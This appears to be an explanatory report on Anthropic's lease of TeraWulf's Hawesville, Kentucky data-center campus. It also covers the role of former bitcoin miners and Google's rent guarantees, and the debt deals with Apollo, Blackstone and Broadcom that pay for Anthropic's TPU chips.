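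In its 30-page order, the commission found that the contract gives existing customers "adequate protections" and covers the possibility that the campus uses much less power than planned, according to Niemeyer's *State utility regulator approves contract for hyperscale data center in Hancock County* (2026). The commission also concluded that the special terms do not give TeraWulf an unreasonable advantage over other customers, according to a TeraWulf press release that tedmag republished as *Kentucky PSC Approves Power Agreement for TeraWulf AI Campus* (2026).

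### Local objections

*Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky* (Skibell, 2026) reports that the project had drawn enough local opposition to get attention in Washington by the time Anthropic signed. Gary Elder, who lives in nearby Lewisport and worked at the smelter for 40 years, told the commissioners that his electricity bills were high and that he feared data centers would raise them further. After the decision, he told Niemeyer that the tax revenue might make the project worthwhile, but added, "We haven't seen the bad yet."

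Big Rivers responds that TeraWulf will help lower customers' bills. Once Big Rivers' earnings reach 1.3 times its interest costs, it uses 60% of any further margin to reduce what customers owe from past losses and returns the other 40% as bill credits. TeraWulf's adder and transmission charge would bring in about $25 million a year. If Big Rivers were already past the threshold and had no new expenses, credits would rise by about $10 million a year. In a weaker year, customers might get no extra credit.

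Residents also raised environmental concerns, including noise. TeraWulf told a public meeting in February that the campus would produce 55 decibels at the property line, about as loud as a refrigerator. Its noise assessment was still unfinished in late June.

TeraWulf's account of its water use changed slightly. In its February slides, the company promised to withdraw no process water, compared with about 550,000 gallons a day at the smelter. In June, Khan told the commission that TeraWulf would take 400,000 to 600,000 gallons from wells on the site to help fill the closed cooling system, and might spray water on outdoor cooling equipment for about 150 hours a year. The well water for this first fill is about what the smelter used in a day, so the claim of much lower water use still holds.

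Johnny Roberts, the county's top elected official, supports the project. In a letter to state officials on 13 August, he called TeraWulf open and responsive. TeraWulf had held its first public meeting 22 days after buying the site, and about 200 people came.

### Jobs and taxes

TeraWulf expects to employ 95 people permanently at Hawesville, about a sixth as many as the smelter did. Most would be operators and technicians. Khan said the tenant might need up to 95 more, which would bring the total to 190. The 800 to 1,000 construction jobs will end when the campus is finished.

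Nothing guarantees that local people will get these jobs. When the Attorney General's office asked Big Rivers what assurances there were, Khan, answering for TeraWulf, said the company favors local and regional workers "to the extent practicable". TeraWulf has held a hiring event for about 60 candidates, introduced local firms to its main contractor, Fluor, and begun planning training courses with a community college in Owensboro.

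The tax benefits look larger. TeraWulf estimates that the project will generate more than $1 billion in state and local taxes over the 20-year lease. For the first full year, it expects more than $15 million in local property taxes, $14 million in state sales tax on electricity, and the $7 million school tax on electricity, or about $36 million from the three. At that rate, these taxes would total $720 million in 20 years, so the $1 billion estimate depends on another $14 million a year from other sources. TeraWulf says the project will also pay state property and income taxes, which it describes as harder to estimate.

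Even the $36 million could fall. The Attorney General's office asked how much of TeraWulf's $3.5 billion to $4.0 billion investment could move to another location, and Khan replied that the figure covers only buildings and permanent infrastructure. But Anthropic's computers are the larger part of the combined investment. They lose value quickly, and Anthropic could remove them. Property tax revenue will fall unless Anthropic keeps replacing old computers with new ones of similar value. Niemeyer reports that the commission noted the tax revenue was "not guaranteed".

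Some changes would raise the total. Khan's investment estimate assumed about 370 MW of computing capacity, less than Anthropic later leased. TeraWulf raised the estimate to between $4.0 billion and $4.5 billion after the commission's decision. The electricity taxes would also bring in more if power prices rose.

### Anthropic's pledge on electricity prices

Anthropic has pledged to cover the electricity price increases that its data centers cause for consumers. The pledge would cover very little if "its data centers" meant only those Anthropic owns, because it owned almost none at the start of 2026. That narrow reading might exclude Hawesville, which TeraWulf owns.

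The power contract already makes TeraWulf pay the costs that the data center imposes directly on its utility, Big Rivers. If the campus needs new lines or equipment, TeraWulf must deposit the estimated cost with Big Rivers and later make up any shortfall. It also pays for all the power Big Rivers buys for it. Anthropic can keep this part of its promise by paying whatever TeraWulf charges it for electricity.

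The contract does not compensate anyone for a rise in market prices. When the campus starts buying up to 482 MW, MISO will have to call on more expensive power plants, and every buyer in the market may pay more. The smelter put similar pressure on prices, but it has not done so since 2022. For every 10 billion kilowatt-hours that other customers buy at market prices, an increase of a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour would cost them $10 million. That is as much as Big Rivers could return in bill credits in a good year, and many of the people paying it would not be Big Rivers' customers.

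Regional power lines could have a similar effect. According to Niemeyer, a lawyer for an environmental group warned that other customers could end up paying for transmission built to serve the data center. The contract requires TeraWulf to pay the charges MISO assigns to Hawesville for regional transmission projects, but it does not affect the share MISO assigns to everyone else.

To keep its pledge in full, Anthropic would have to work out how much of any price increase Hawesville caused, which is difficult because fuel costs, weather and other new data centers also affect prices. The commission's rulings do not require this calculation, and TeraWulf did not mention the pledge in its energy plan, so consumers depend on Anthropic to do the calculation voluntarily.

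Anthropic could instead try to prevent the increase by paying for new power plants. The contract would allow this, since TeraWulf can ask Big Rivers to buy from a particular plant. The plant would have to be new, because buying from an existing one would only take power from other customers.

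## Why are former bitcoin miners supplying Anthropic?

Bitcoin miners spent years acquiring large power connections, which are now among the hardest things for AI companies to get. But lenders doubted both the miners and the young companies that wanted to rent from them. Google removed much of that doubt in 2025 by guaranteeing the rent owed by Fluidstack, a neocloud that leases buildings from miners and runs them for AI companies. Anthropic is set to use a miner's campus in Louisiana through Fluidstack, but it leases directly from TeraWulf at Hawesville.

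### What miners own and what they lack

A bitcoin miner runs computers that repeat a simple calculation trillions of times a second for a chance to earn new bitcoins. Electricity is the main running cost, so miners looked for large amounts of cheap power, often next to old factories and power plants. TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus stands beside a closed coal plant in western New York and has two 345-kilovolt transmission lines, according to TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025).

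AI companies want these connections, the land around them and people who can run hundreds of megawatts of electrical equipment. TeraWulf's managers had worked in the power industry before they mined bitcoin. Prager founded Beowulf Energy, and Khan spent almost 20 years there on acquisitions and project development, according to 智东西's *锁定1276亿大单！谷歌出手担保，Anthropic算力提供方的巨型数据中心开建* (2026). That experience matters more at Hawesville than experience in mining, because the smelter site had no bitcoin mine to convert.

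Mining buildings are much less useful to an AI company. Many are simple sheds cooled by fans, but the newest AI chips are packed so closely that they need liquid cooling. A miner also needs little backup power, since an outage loses it only a few hours' income. An AI company serving users usually wants more protection from outages, though little is planned for Hawesville. TeraWulf is therefore putting up new buildings for Fluidstack at Lake Mariner, which will cost about $8.9 million per MW (Griffin, 2026, *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*).

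Miners also had no record of building to AI standards, and their credit was weak. Core Scientific, one of the largest American miners, filed for bankruptcy in December 2022 after the price of bitcoin fell. Lenders were unlikely to finance a billion-dollar building based on mining income alone.

### Why a miner prefers rent to bitcoin

Mining income is hard to predict. The bitcoin network releases new coins at a set rate and shares them among miners according to their computing power. The rate halves about every four years, most recently in April 2024. A miner earns less when the price falls, when competitors add machines or when the rate halves, and it cannot pass on a higher electricity bill. A lease, by contrast, fixes the income for ten years or more.

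Leases are also more profitable than mining once the buildings are finished. In the first half of 2025, when all of TeraWulf's revenue came from mining, direct costs were 57% of revenue, compared with a target of about 15% for its leases. The company still mines at Lake Mariner but is repurposing part of its equipment there for leased data centers. In the third quarter of 2026, leases brought in $63 million of its $76.2 million revenue, and mining revenue was down 69.5% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *TeraWulf Revenue Climbs 50.7% as HPC Leasing Reaches 83% of Sales* (2026).

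The biggest advantage may be the ability to borrow. TeraWulf had $91 million of cash at the end of June 2025 and signed its first Fluidstack leases in August. By the end of October it had raised about $5.2 billion. That included $3.2 billion of secured notes at 7.75% interest and $1 billion of convertible notes, which lenders can exchange for shares (TeraWulf, 2025). In October, a second sale of convertible notes raised most of the rest.

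In exchange, the miner takes on construction. A leased building earns nothing until it passes its tests, whereas mining machines earn as soon as they have power. The miner also gives up the chance of a large profit if bitcoin's price soars.

### How the Fluidstack and Google arrangement works

At Lake Mariner, the arrangement has four steps:

1. TeraWulf leases a new building to Fluidstack for ten years. Rent starts when TeraWulf completes the building.
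2. Google guarantees part of Fluidstack's rent. In return, TeraWulf gives Google warrants, which are rights to buy new shares at a fixed price, in this case one cent each.
3. TeraWulf borrows most of the construction money from lenders who rely on Google's guarantee.
4. An AI company uses the space and pays Fluidstack, which runs the site.

Google's guarantee of each building starts only when that building's lease does. Until then, Google pledges its warrants to the lenders, which gives them some protection during construction. The first $600 million of the guarantee took effect when TeraWulf delivered one building in July 2026.

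If Fluidstack stops paying or becomes insolvent, Google has 30 days to verify the default and decide what to do. It can pay the overdue rent and take over the lease, or let the lease end and pay TeraWulf a termination fee. During the first six years, Google has to take over the lease if the computers installed in the building could use at least half of its planned power. If Fluidstack misses a payment but isn't insolvent, Google can also postpone the decision and cover the rent in the meantime.

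The termination fee goes into an account agreed with the lenders. Google then receives a share of the TeraWulf subsidiary that holds the building. That share equals the fee divided by the building's development cost. A full takeover might not last for the rest of the ten years, because Google's form of agreement includes a right to end the lease early.

The guarantee is closer in size to the construction debt than to the rent. Google guaranteed $3.2 billion at Lake Mariner, the same amount TeraWulf borrowed through its secured notes. That is about $9 million per MW, close to the cost of the buildings but less than half the rent Fluidstack owes. If Fluidstack stopped paying and the building stood empty, lenders could still recover most of their money, but TeraWulf's shareholders would lose the rent not covered by the guarantee.

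Google's warrants now cost those shareholders less than in June. They cover about 73.5 million shares, which would be worth about $860 million at TeraWulf's closing price of $11.70 on 4 November 2026. That is roughly half the June value but still more than a quarter of the amount guaranteed.

The AI company using the building gets weaker protection than the lenders. If Google takes over the lease, it must let a Fluidstack customer that needs at least 200 MW stay for up to 12 months on commercially reasonable terms. After that, Google can use the space itself or rent it to someone else. If Fluidstack failed, an AI company could therefore lose a campus within about a year, even if it had paid every bill on time.

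Google used the same approach with another miner, Cipher Mining, now called Cipher Digital. Weiss (2025) reported that Fluidstack signed a ten-year lease worth about $3 billion for a Cipher site in Colorado City, Texas. Google guaranteed $1.4 billion and received 5.4% of Cipher.

### Which of the sites serve Anthropic?

| Campus | Tenant | Size | Initial term | Contracted revenue | Google's guarantee |
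|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner, New York | Fluidstack | More than 360 MW | 10 years | $6.7 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Abernathy, Texas | Fluidstack | 168 MW | 25 years | $9.5 billion | $1.3 billion |
| River Bend, Louisiana | Fluidstack | 245 MW | 15 years | $7.0 billion | Rent for the initial term |
| Hawesville, Kentucky | Anthropic | 401 MW | 20 years | $19 billion | Anthropic's obligations, once each building is complete |

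Besides Hawesville, the clear case of a former bitcoin miner supplying Anthropic is Hut 8's River Bend site. Hut 8 named Anthropic as the user when it announced the lease in December 2025. Fluidstack is the tenant and will run the site, and the first hall is due in the second quarter of 2027. The lease covers only 245 MW, but Hut 8 said the partnership could grow to as much as 2,295 MW at River Bend and other sites.

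TeraWulf signed two leases with Fluidstack on 13 August 2025 for a little over 200 MW at Lake Mariner. Five days later, TeraWulf (2025) announced a third lease, for another 160 MW. According to Cooley, the three leases will bring in about $16 billion if Fluidstack uses all its extension options.

When TeraWulf announced these leases, it did not name the AI company that would use Lake Mariner. The 200 MW threshold in Google's agreement suggests the parties expected one customer to take most or all of the first two buildings. The agreement also has rules for Google-owned computers at the site, so the customer may be using Google's TPUs. Both clues fit Anthropic, but they also fit Google itself or another company that rents TPUs.

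The evidence for Abernathy is similar. Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Joint Venture With TeraWulf* (2025) describes the user as a "global hyperscale AI platform developing frontier-scale foundation models". "Hyperscale" usually refers to companies with enormous data centers of their own, so it is an odd description of Anthropic in 2025. But Anthropic's $50 billion building program with Fluidstack began with sites in New York and Texas, the same states as Lake Mariner and Abernathy. The match is suggestive, but it doesn't identify either campus as an Anthropic site.

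Google's terms at Abernathy were much better for TeraWulf's shareholders than those at Lake Mariner two months earlier. TeraWulf gave Google no warrants at Abernathy (TeraWulf, 2025). The guarantee was again close to the cost of construction, at about $7.7 million per MW, even though the lease was 15 years longer.

Hut 8 also did not name the tenant of Beacon Point, its Texas campus, when it announced that lease in May 2026. Anthropic is a plausible tenant because it works with Hut 8 in Louisiana, but Hut 8 could as easily have found another customer.

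### What changed at Hawesville

At Hawesville, Anthropic holds the lease itself, so it can stay as long as it pays the rent, even if Fluidstack fails. It also avoids paying an intermediary. But it must arrange for someone to run the computers, and it owes the rent for 20 years. If it used a site through Fluidstack, it would owe only what it had promised Fluidstack, which could be for a shorter period.

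Google's role is similar to its role at Lake Mariner, except that it now guarantees Anthropic. Fleury told investors in November that if Anthropic defaults, Google must either take over the lease or make a payment that reduces TeraWulf's debt. He also said that TeraWulf can recover the cost of the guarantee from its tenant. Anthropic may therefore pay most or all of Google's fee.

Google signed a separate guarantee for each of the three buildings, according to *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases* (Moadel, 2026). Each guarantee starts when the last hall in that building is ready, so lenders could have protection on the first building while TeraWulf is still finishing the third.

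Anthropic still depends on Google even when it deals directly with TeraWulf. Google supplies Anthropic with chips and cloud services, and if Anthropic ran short of money, Google could also become the tenant of the campus housing Anthropic's computers. Once Anthropic's credit rating is strong enough to end the guarantee, it could lease from a miner without anyone's help.

### Is Anthropic paying more than Fluidstack?

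Hawesville has the highest average rent of the four campuses, 27% more than Lake Mariner. Much of the gap comes from lease length. Rent usually rises each year, so the extra years in a longer lease raise its average. Rent in TeraWulf's Lake Mariner leases rises by about 3% a year, judging from the totals with and without extensions.

One way to correct for this is to assume that every rent rises by 2.7% a year, the rate that would explain the totals at Hawesville. The first year's rent would then be:

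| Campus | Average rent per kilowatt a month | Estimated first-year rent |
|---|---|---|
| Hawesville | $197 | $151 |
| Abernathy | $188 | $134 |
| River Bend | $159 | $131 |
| Lake Mariner | $155 | $137 |

On this estimate, Hawesville starts only about 10% above Lake Mariner, and Abernathy drops from second to third. The remaining gap could reflect higher building costs at Hawesville, since average yearly rent is roughly a fifth of construction cost at both campuses.

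The leases also differ in who pays the running costs. Lake Mariner has a "modified gross" lease, in which the landlord pays some of them out of the rent. At River Bend, Fluidstack pays them on top of the rent. TeraWulf's actual lease revenue at Lake Mariner was about $206 per kilowatt a month in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of $155 for the Fluidstack leases. Some of that revenue came from older halls with a different tenant, and it may include charges beyond the basic rent.

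More importantly, an AI company pays Fluidstack more than the $155 that Fluidstack pays TeraWulf, because Fluidstack has to cover its own costs and make a profit. Anthropic pays the Hawesville rent without that markup but pays operating costs separately, so its total cost could be higher or lower than at a Fluidstack site.

### Can the miners deliver?

Sceptics worry first about debt. TeraWulf paid $131 million of interest in the first half of 2026, about two and a half times the $53 million it earned from leases. By the end of June it had borrowed about $5.2 billion and held $3.0 billion of cash. Its balance sheet showed only $148 million of equity, but this makes the company look weaker than it is, because its liabilities included $1.8 billion for Google's warrants, which TeraWulf will settle in shares.

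Interest should take up a smaller share of rent as buildings open. TeraWulf expects its leases to be earning about $700 million a year by the end of March 2027, and annual interest on the $3.2 billion of secured notes is $248 million. But the company plans to borrow another $5 billion for Hawesville, and its lower share price makes it harder to balance new debt with new equity. TeraWulf sold shares at $19 in April, 62% more than the closing price on 4 November. Prager says the company already has the equity Hawesville needs.

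Another fear is that miners will start sites that never get tenants or power. Prager replied that TeraWulf secures power, a tenant, fixed-price contracts and financing before it builds (Moadel, 2026, *TeraWulf Jumps 7% as CEO Pushes Back on Stranded Data Center Fears*). "We may move dirt early, but we don't build on spec," he wrote. Hawesville only partly fits this description. It has power and a tenant, but in November workers were installing the pilings before TeraWulf and Fluor had finished setting a maximum price and before the main bond sale. The risk there is that construction or borrowing becomes more expensive.

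TeraWulf's delivery record so far shows short delays:

| Capacity | Earlier target | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner, first Fluidstack building (CB-3) | First half of 2026 | Lease began 13 July 2026 |
| Lake Mariner, first hall of second building (CB-4) | Rent from late September 2026 | Rent expected "shortly" as of early November |
| Lake Mariner, third building (CB-5) | Second half of 2026 | End of March 2027 |
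| Hawesville, full campus | Early 2028 | Second quarter of 2028 |

The September target for CB-4 comes from The Block's *TeraWulf’s HPC leasing revenue jumps 52%, widening lead over bitcoin mining*. TeraWulf has kept costs at Lake Mariner within its original range of $8 million to $10 million per MW, and its latest estimate is slightly below the one it gave in August. Khan said in November that the engineering drawings for Hawesville were about 90% complete and that TeraWulf had secured more than 80% of the equipment with long delivery times.

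The best evidence that a miner can deliver at this scale comes from Core Scientific, which left bankruptcy in 2024. It was billing customers for 485 MW in the third quarter of 2026, more than the planned size of Hawesville, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026). Its colocation revenue rose nearly 60% in three months to $215.4 million. TeraWulf had 102 MW earning rent in the same quarter, so Hawesville is much larger than what it has finished.

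Short delays can still be expensive for Anthropic. If it had bought all $10 billion of computers for Hawesville and they sat unused for three months of a five-year working life, it would lose about $500 million of their value, more than half the average annual rent. Anthropic can limit the loss by timing its purchases to match the opening of each hall, provided TeraWulf warns it of delays early enough.

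State politics could also make a miner's power connection less valuable. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced a moratorium on data centers in 2026, though Prager said it would not delay TeraWulf's projects there. Texas's governor-elect has promised a moratorium too, which would affect Cipher and the miner IREN most because all their planned sites are there. On 4 November, Cipher's shares fell 18% and IREN's 9%. A similar change in Kentucky would be less of a risk to Hawesville, because the state has approved its power contract and construction has begun.

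## What is Anthropic having built for its own use?

In November 2025, eight months before the Hawesville lease, Anthropic (2025) announced that it would invest $50 billion in American data centers with Fluidstack, starting in Texas and New York. The sites would open throughout 2026. This was the first major build-out that Anthropic had taken on directly rather than through cloud companies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025). Anthropic has since extended the approach to other partners and now calls it Anthropic Direct.

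### The Fluidstack campuses

Anthropic did not name the campuses in its announcement. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) lists five campuses in the program, including Lake Mariner and Abernathy. TeraWulf did not name the final user of either campus when it announced the leases.

| Campus | Developer | Critical IT load | Construction debt | Debt per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
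| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 million |

The five campuses total 1,428 MW, about three and a half times the size of Hawesville. Meridian Arc, the largest, is probably in Indiana. The other four are in New York, Texas and Louisiana, and *Anthropic's S-1*, by Augment, lists those three states and Indiana as the reported locations of Anthropic's leased TPUs.

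River Bend and Meridian Arc have borrowed about 60% more per MW than the other three. The bonds planned for Hawesville are close to that higher level, at about $12.5 million per MW. Construction may have become more expensive, or lenders may now be willing to cover more of the cost, and both seem to be true at Hawesville.

Anthropic says its first dedicated facility began operating in 2026. It is probably at Lake Mariner, where Fluidstack's first lease started on 13 July. Epoch AI wrote on 12 August that the first TPU racks were being installed. Much of the program will open later than the original announcement suggested, since the third Lake Mariner building and River Bend's first hall are both due in 2027.

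Other companies are raising nearly all the money for the plan, which Anthropic called a $50 billion investment. Anthropic's contribution is a promise to pay rent, which the other companies borrow against. Developers have borrowed $15.2 billion for the five campuses, and a separate company is borrowing $34.5 billion for chips to put in them, for a total of $49.7 billion. That total may be close to Anthropic's figure only by coincidence, since it leaves out the developers' own money. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub.

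### Buildings first, chips later

Forlini reports from the prospectus of 26 October that, under Anthropic Direct, partners find the land, secure the power, provide the buildings and run the sites. Anthropic leases the chips. In the prospectus, it names a Fluidstack subsidiary as a provider of development and operations services.

Anthropic says its strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments". It says it starts early because customers have consistently wanted more computing than it had, and because it has underestimated its needs before. Arranging a powered building on a new site takes years, whereas Anthropic usually obtains computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, so it can choose the chips later.

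Waiting to choose the chips has two advantages. They cost more than twice as much as the building, so Anthropic puts off the larger commitment until it knows more about demand. It can also choose from newer chips. Claude runs on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and Anthropic can fill a finished hall with whichever offer the best value, as long as the cooling and power equipment suits them.

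In practice, Anthropic can't wait long before committing to chips, because TeraWulf's construction cycle is 12 to 15 months, about as long as the lead time for chips. For a hall opening at the end of 2027, Anthropic would have to commit in the second half of 2026. If it waited longer, it would pay rent on an empty hall. At Hawesville's average rent, a year's delay in filling the whole campus would cost $950 million.

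Anthropic currently seems more worried about having too little capacity than too much. According to Vaughan's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint*, the company has been pressing its partners to open leased sites sooner because each server it switches on early could be very profitable.

### How Anthropic leases its chips

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic needed more than 1 GW of TPUs for the Fluidstack sites, at a cost of about $35 billion. On 9 June, the investment firm Apollo announced a financing that lets Anthropic get the chips without buying them (Apollo, 2026). Apollo's partners in the deal are Blackstone, a rival investment firm, and Broadcom, the chip company that develops TPUs with Google.

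Apollo's Atlas SP Partners unit set up a company to own the chips, according to Quartz (2026). The company is a special-purpose vehicle, which exists only for one transaction and keeps its debts separate from those of the other parties. It borrows from investors, buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the investors with interest. If Anthropic stops paying, the investors have a claim on the racks.

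The investors provide the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt never gets far ahead of the equipment that secures it. Epoch AI expects the vehicle to have received about $24 billion by summer 2027.

The $34.5 billion of debt has three parts:

- A1 notes: $6 billion, paying one percentage point more than US government bonds.
- A2 notes: $24 billion, paying 5.75%.
- B notes: $4.5 billion, paying 8.5%.

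The A1 and A2 notes are repaid before the B notes, and only they have Broadcom's support. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. If a sale raises too little to repay the A1 and A2 notes, Broadcom pays the difference. Its maximum exposure is $29 billion, according to its June quarterly report, cited by Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*. The vehicle also has about $800 million of shareholders' money, which absorbs the first losses.

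Broadcom's support makes the chips cheaper for Anthropic to lease. The A2 notes pay 2.75 percentage points less than the B notes, a saving of up to $660 million a year on $24 billion. The guarantee itself saves less than that, because A2 investors are repaid first and would accept a lower rate anyway. In return, Broadcom sells about $35 billion of equipment to a customer that could not easily have paid for it otherwise.

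Anthropic's rent for these chips is probably about $8 billion a year. Repaying $34.5 billion over five years at an average interest rate of 6% would take equal payments of about $8.2 billion a year. The payments could be somewhat lower if the investors expect to recover part of their money by selling or re-leasing the chips afterwards.

News reports gave slightly different totals for this deal. Bloomberg's *Apollo, Blackstone Weigh $35 Billion Financing for Broadcom* (2026) reported that lenders were discussing roughly $35 billion in early May. By the end of the month, The Next Web's *Apollo and Blackstone shop a $36bn debt deal* (2026) put the figure at about $36 billion. At that stage the A2 notes were to be $25 billion, $1 billion more than in the final deal. The final total, including the shareholders' money, is $35.3 billion, which Apollo rounded to $35 billion.

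### The second chip deal

A larger deal followed in October. Broadcom had been in talks since August about more than $60 billion of debt to fund chips for Anthropic and others (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips*). On 26 October, the day Anthropic published its prospectus, the companies announced $63 billion from Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone. *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters report published by KSL, describes a newly formed vehicle that will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027.

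*Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return* (Chang, 2026) reports that the deal, code-named North Star, covers TPUs with a capacity of about 1.5 GW. At $63 billion, the deal comes to $42 million per MW, compared with at most $35 million in the first deal. Newer chips and more networking equipment could explain the increase, and each megawatt may also provide more computing power.

Borrowing has become more expensive too. About $43.5 billion of the debt is senior and has Broadcom's support. The remaining $19.5 billion or so does not, and Anthropic offered Blackstone a total return of more than 10% to provide part of it, compared with the 8.5% investors accepted on the B notes in June. The figures are not exactly comparable, because a total return can include fees.

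Broadcom's guarantee also works differently this time. If Anthropic defaults and the racks sell for less than 72.5% of the unpaid lease amount, Broadcom must pay the difference, according to 董's *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资*, which relays reports from Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal. For example, if Anthropic still owed $40 billion, the guaranteed amount would be $29 billion. If the racks sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay the remaining $14 billion.

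The deal nearly fell through. 董 reports that some banks considered leaving because they thought the pay was too low for the risk, and many were still struggling to sell earlier AI loans. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spent the final weekend negotiating with them and agreed to higher interest rates and better protection against losses. The banks plan to sell about $21 billion of bonds in early 2027 to reduce their exposure.

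Epoch AI concluded in August that a lack of financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing. North Star partly supports that view, since Anthropic and Broadcom obtained almost twice as much money as in June. But the financing required last-minute concessions from a supplier with a strong balance sheet. Moody's, the rating agency, considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that several such deals in a short period would increase Broadcom's risk.

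### What are the $42 billion Broadcom notes?

Broadcom also agreed to lend to Anthropic itself. The contract took effect on 31 March 2026 and allows up to $42 billion of notes, a form of loan, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). When an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom its quarterly equipment rent, Anthropic can issue a note for the amount instead of paying, so it never receives cash from the loan.

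This lets Anthropic use chips now and pay for them later, at 9% interest a year, or 13% for notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of collecting it in cash. At 9%, $10 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $15.6 billion in five years.

The notes are therefore a different arrangement from either vehicle:

| | First vehicle | North Star | Broadcom notes |
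|---|---|---|---|
| Date | June 2026 | October 2026 | March 2026 |
| Amount | $34.5 billion | $63 billion | Up to $42 billion |
| Borrower | Special-purpose vehicle | Another special-purpose vehicle | Anthropic |
| Lenders | Apollo's funds, Blackstone and others | Banks, Blackstone and others | Broadcom |
| What the money pays for | Chips | Chips and networking equipment | Rent owed to Broadcom |

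董 puts North Star's senior loans at about $42 billion, slightly below the Reuters figure, and separately mentions Broadcom's $42 billion commitment to Anthropic. The two are easy to confuse, but banks lend the first to a vehicle with Broadcom's support, while the second is credit that Broadcom gives Anthropic.

Adding the three amounts would not give a good estimate of how much equipment Anthropic is getting, because the vehicles' debt buys chips, whereas the notes only postpone rent. The debt and the notes could also cover some of the same chips, if Broadcom sells one of the vehicles equipment that it has leased to Anthropic.

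Some critics call this circular financing, because Broadcom sells the chips, guarantees much of the debt that pays for them and lends Anthropic money for rent. The criticism is strongest for the notes, because Broadcom provides the credit used to pay itself. In the vehicles, outside investors supply money, and about $24 billion of it across the two deals has no Broadcom guarantee. But if Anthropic failed, Broadcom could simultaneously lose a customer, have to pay on two guarantees and hold notes worth little.

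### Is Anthropic Direct cheaper?

Anthropic expects Anthropic Direct to bring "long-term economic advantages" and to take a growing share of its computing spending. 22V Research (2026), which advises investors, estimates that a powered building costs about $2 million per MW a year, while recent contracts for fully equipped computing capacity cost about $16 million per MW a year. According to Vested Finance's *Anthropic is spending billions to make sure AI demand never runs out*, a contract with the neocloud Nscale costs roughly $45 billion over six years for 460 MW, or about $16.3 million per MW a year.

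The gap between $2 million and $16 million is misleading as a measure of savings, because the cheaper price leaves out the chips. A fuller comparison adds them, along with electricity:

| Yearly cost per MW | With chips at the first vehicle's price | With chips at North Star's price |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | $8.2 million | $10.4 million |
| Building, at Hawesville's average rent | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |
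| Electricity, at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.6 million | $0.6 million |
| Total | $11.2 million | $13.4 million |

The first column assumes exactly 1 GW of chips, and the second assumes an average interest rate of 7.5%. On these figures, Anthropic would save about 15% to 30% compared with paying $16 million. Fees to Fluidstack or another operator would reduce the saving. The comparison also treats a megawatt of TPUs as equal to a megawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, which the Nscale and Lambda contracts provide, though the two may do different amounts of work.

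Savings should be larger where Anthropic Direct replaces short-term rentals. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts in the third quarter of 2026 and said it cost "significantly more" than its multi-year capacity, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which quotes the prospectus as amended on 2 November. Anthropic plans to replace such rentals as its dedicated sites open.

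### Does it make Anthropic more independent?

Anthropic's other aim is to rely less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell it computing capacity and compete with it. They might serve themselves first, and Anthropic warns that cloud companies can also learn about its business and computing needs and could use that knowledge in their own plans. A landlord that only supplies power and cooling would learn much less.

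But Anthropic Direct does little to reduce Anthropic's dependence on Google, which co-designs the TPUs and guarantees rent at Fluidstack's campuses and at Hawesville. 22V Research expects Broadcom's custom chips to make up more than 70% of Anthropic's computing by the end of the decade. If that forecast is right, Anthropic's chips will become less varied even though it will have more landlords to choose from.

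### Developers beyond the miners

Anthropic is also helping investors create new sites. On 10 August 2026, the Australian financial group Macquarie (2026) announced a company called Theseus Infrastructure with Anthropic and GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves. Theseus will develop and operate data centers, initially in the United States, and lease them to Anthropic under long-term agreements.

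Macquarie's funds and GIC will own Theseus and provide most of the equity for each project. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, describes Anthropic as paying only rent and local electricity costs. That may be slightly overstated, because Macquarie did not say who will provide the rest of the equity. It also did not announce any sites, capacity or rents.

Theseus gives Anthropic more influence over where it builds. Anthropic will help choose sites before anyone develops them and will be the main tenant at each, whereas at Hawesville it had to compete for a site that TeraWulf had already chosen. The disadvantage is that a new site may have to wait years for power, which Hawesville already has.

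By June, Anthropic was negotiating with many other landlords. It had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements for American data centers totaling over 1 GW, The Information reported, according to a Reuters summary carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. If the total was only slightly over 1 GW, the average site was less than a quarter the size of Hawesville. Anthropic had also discussed having Google guarantee its rent. The Information described data centers that Anthropic would manage itself, but Anthropic says in its prospectus that partners will run them, so the plan may have changed over the summer.

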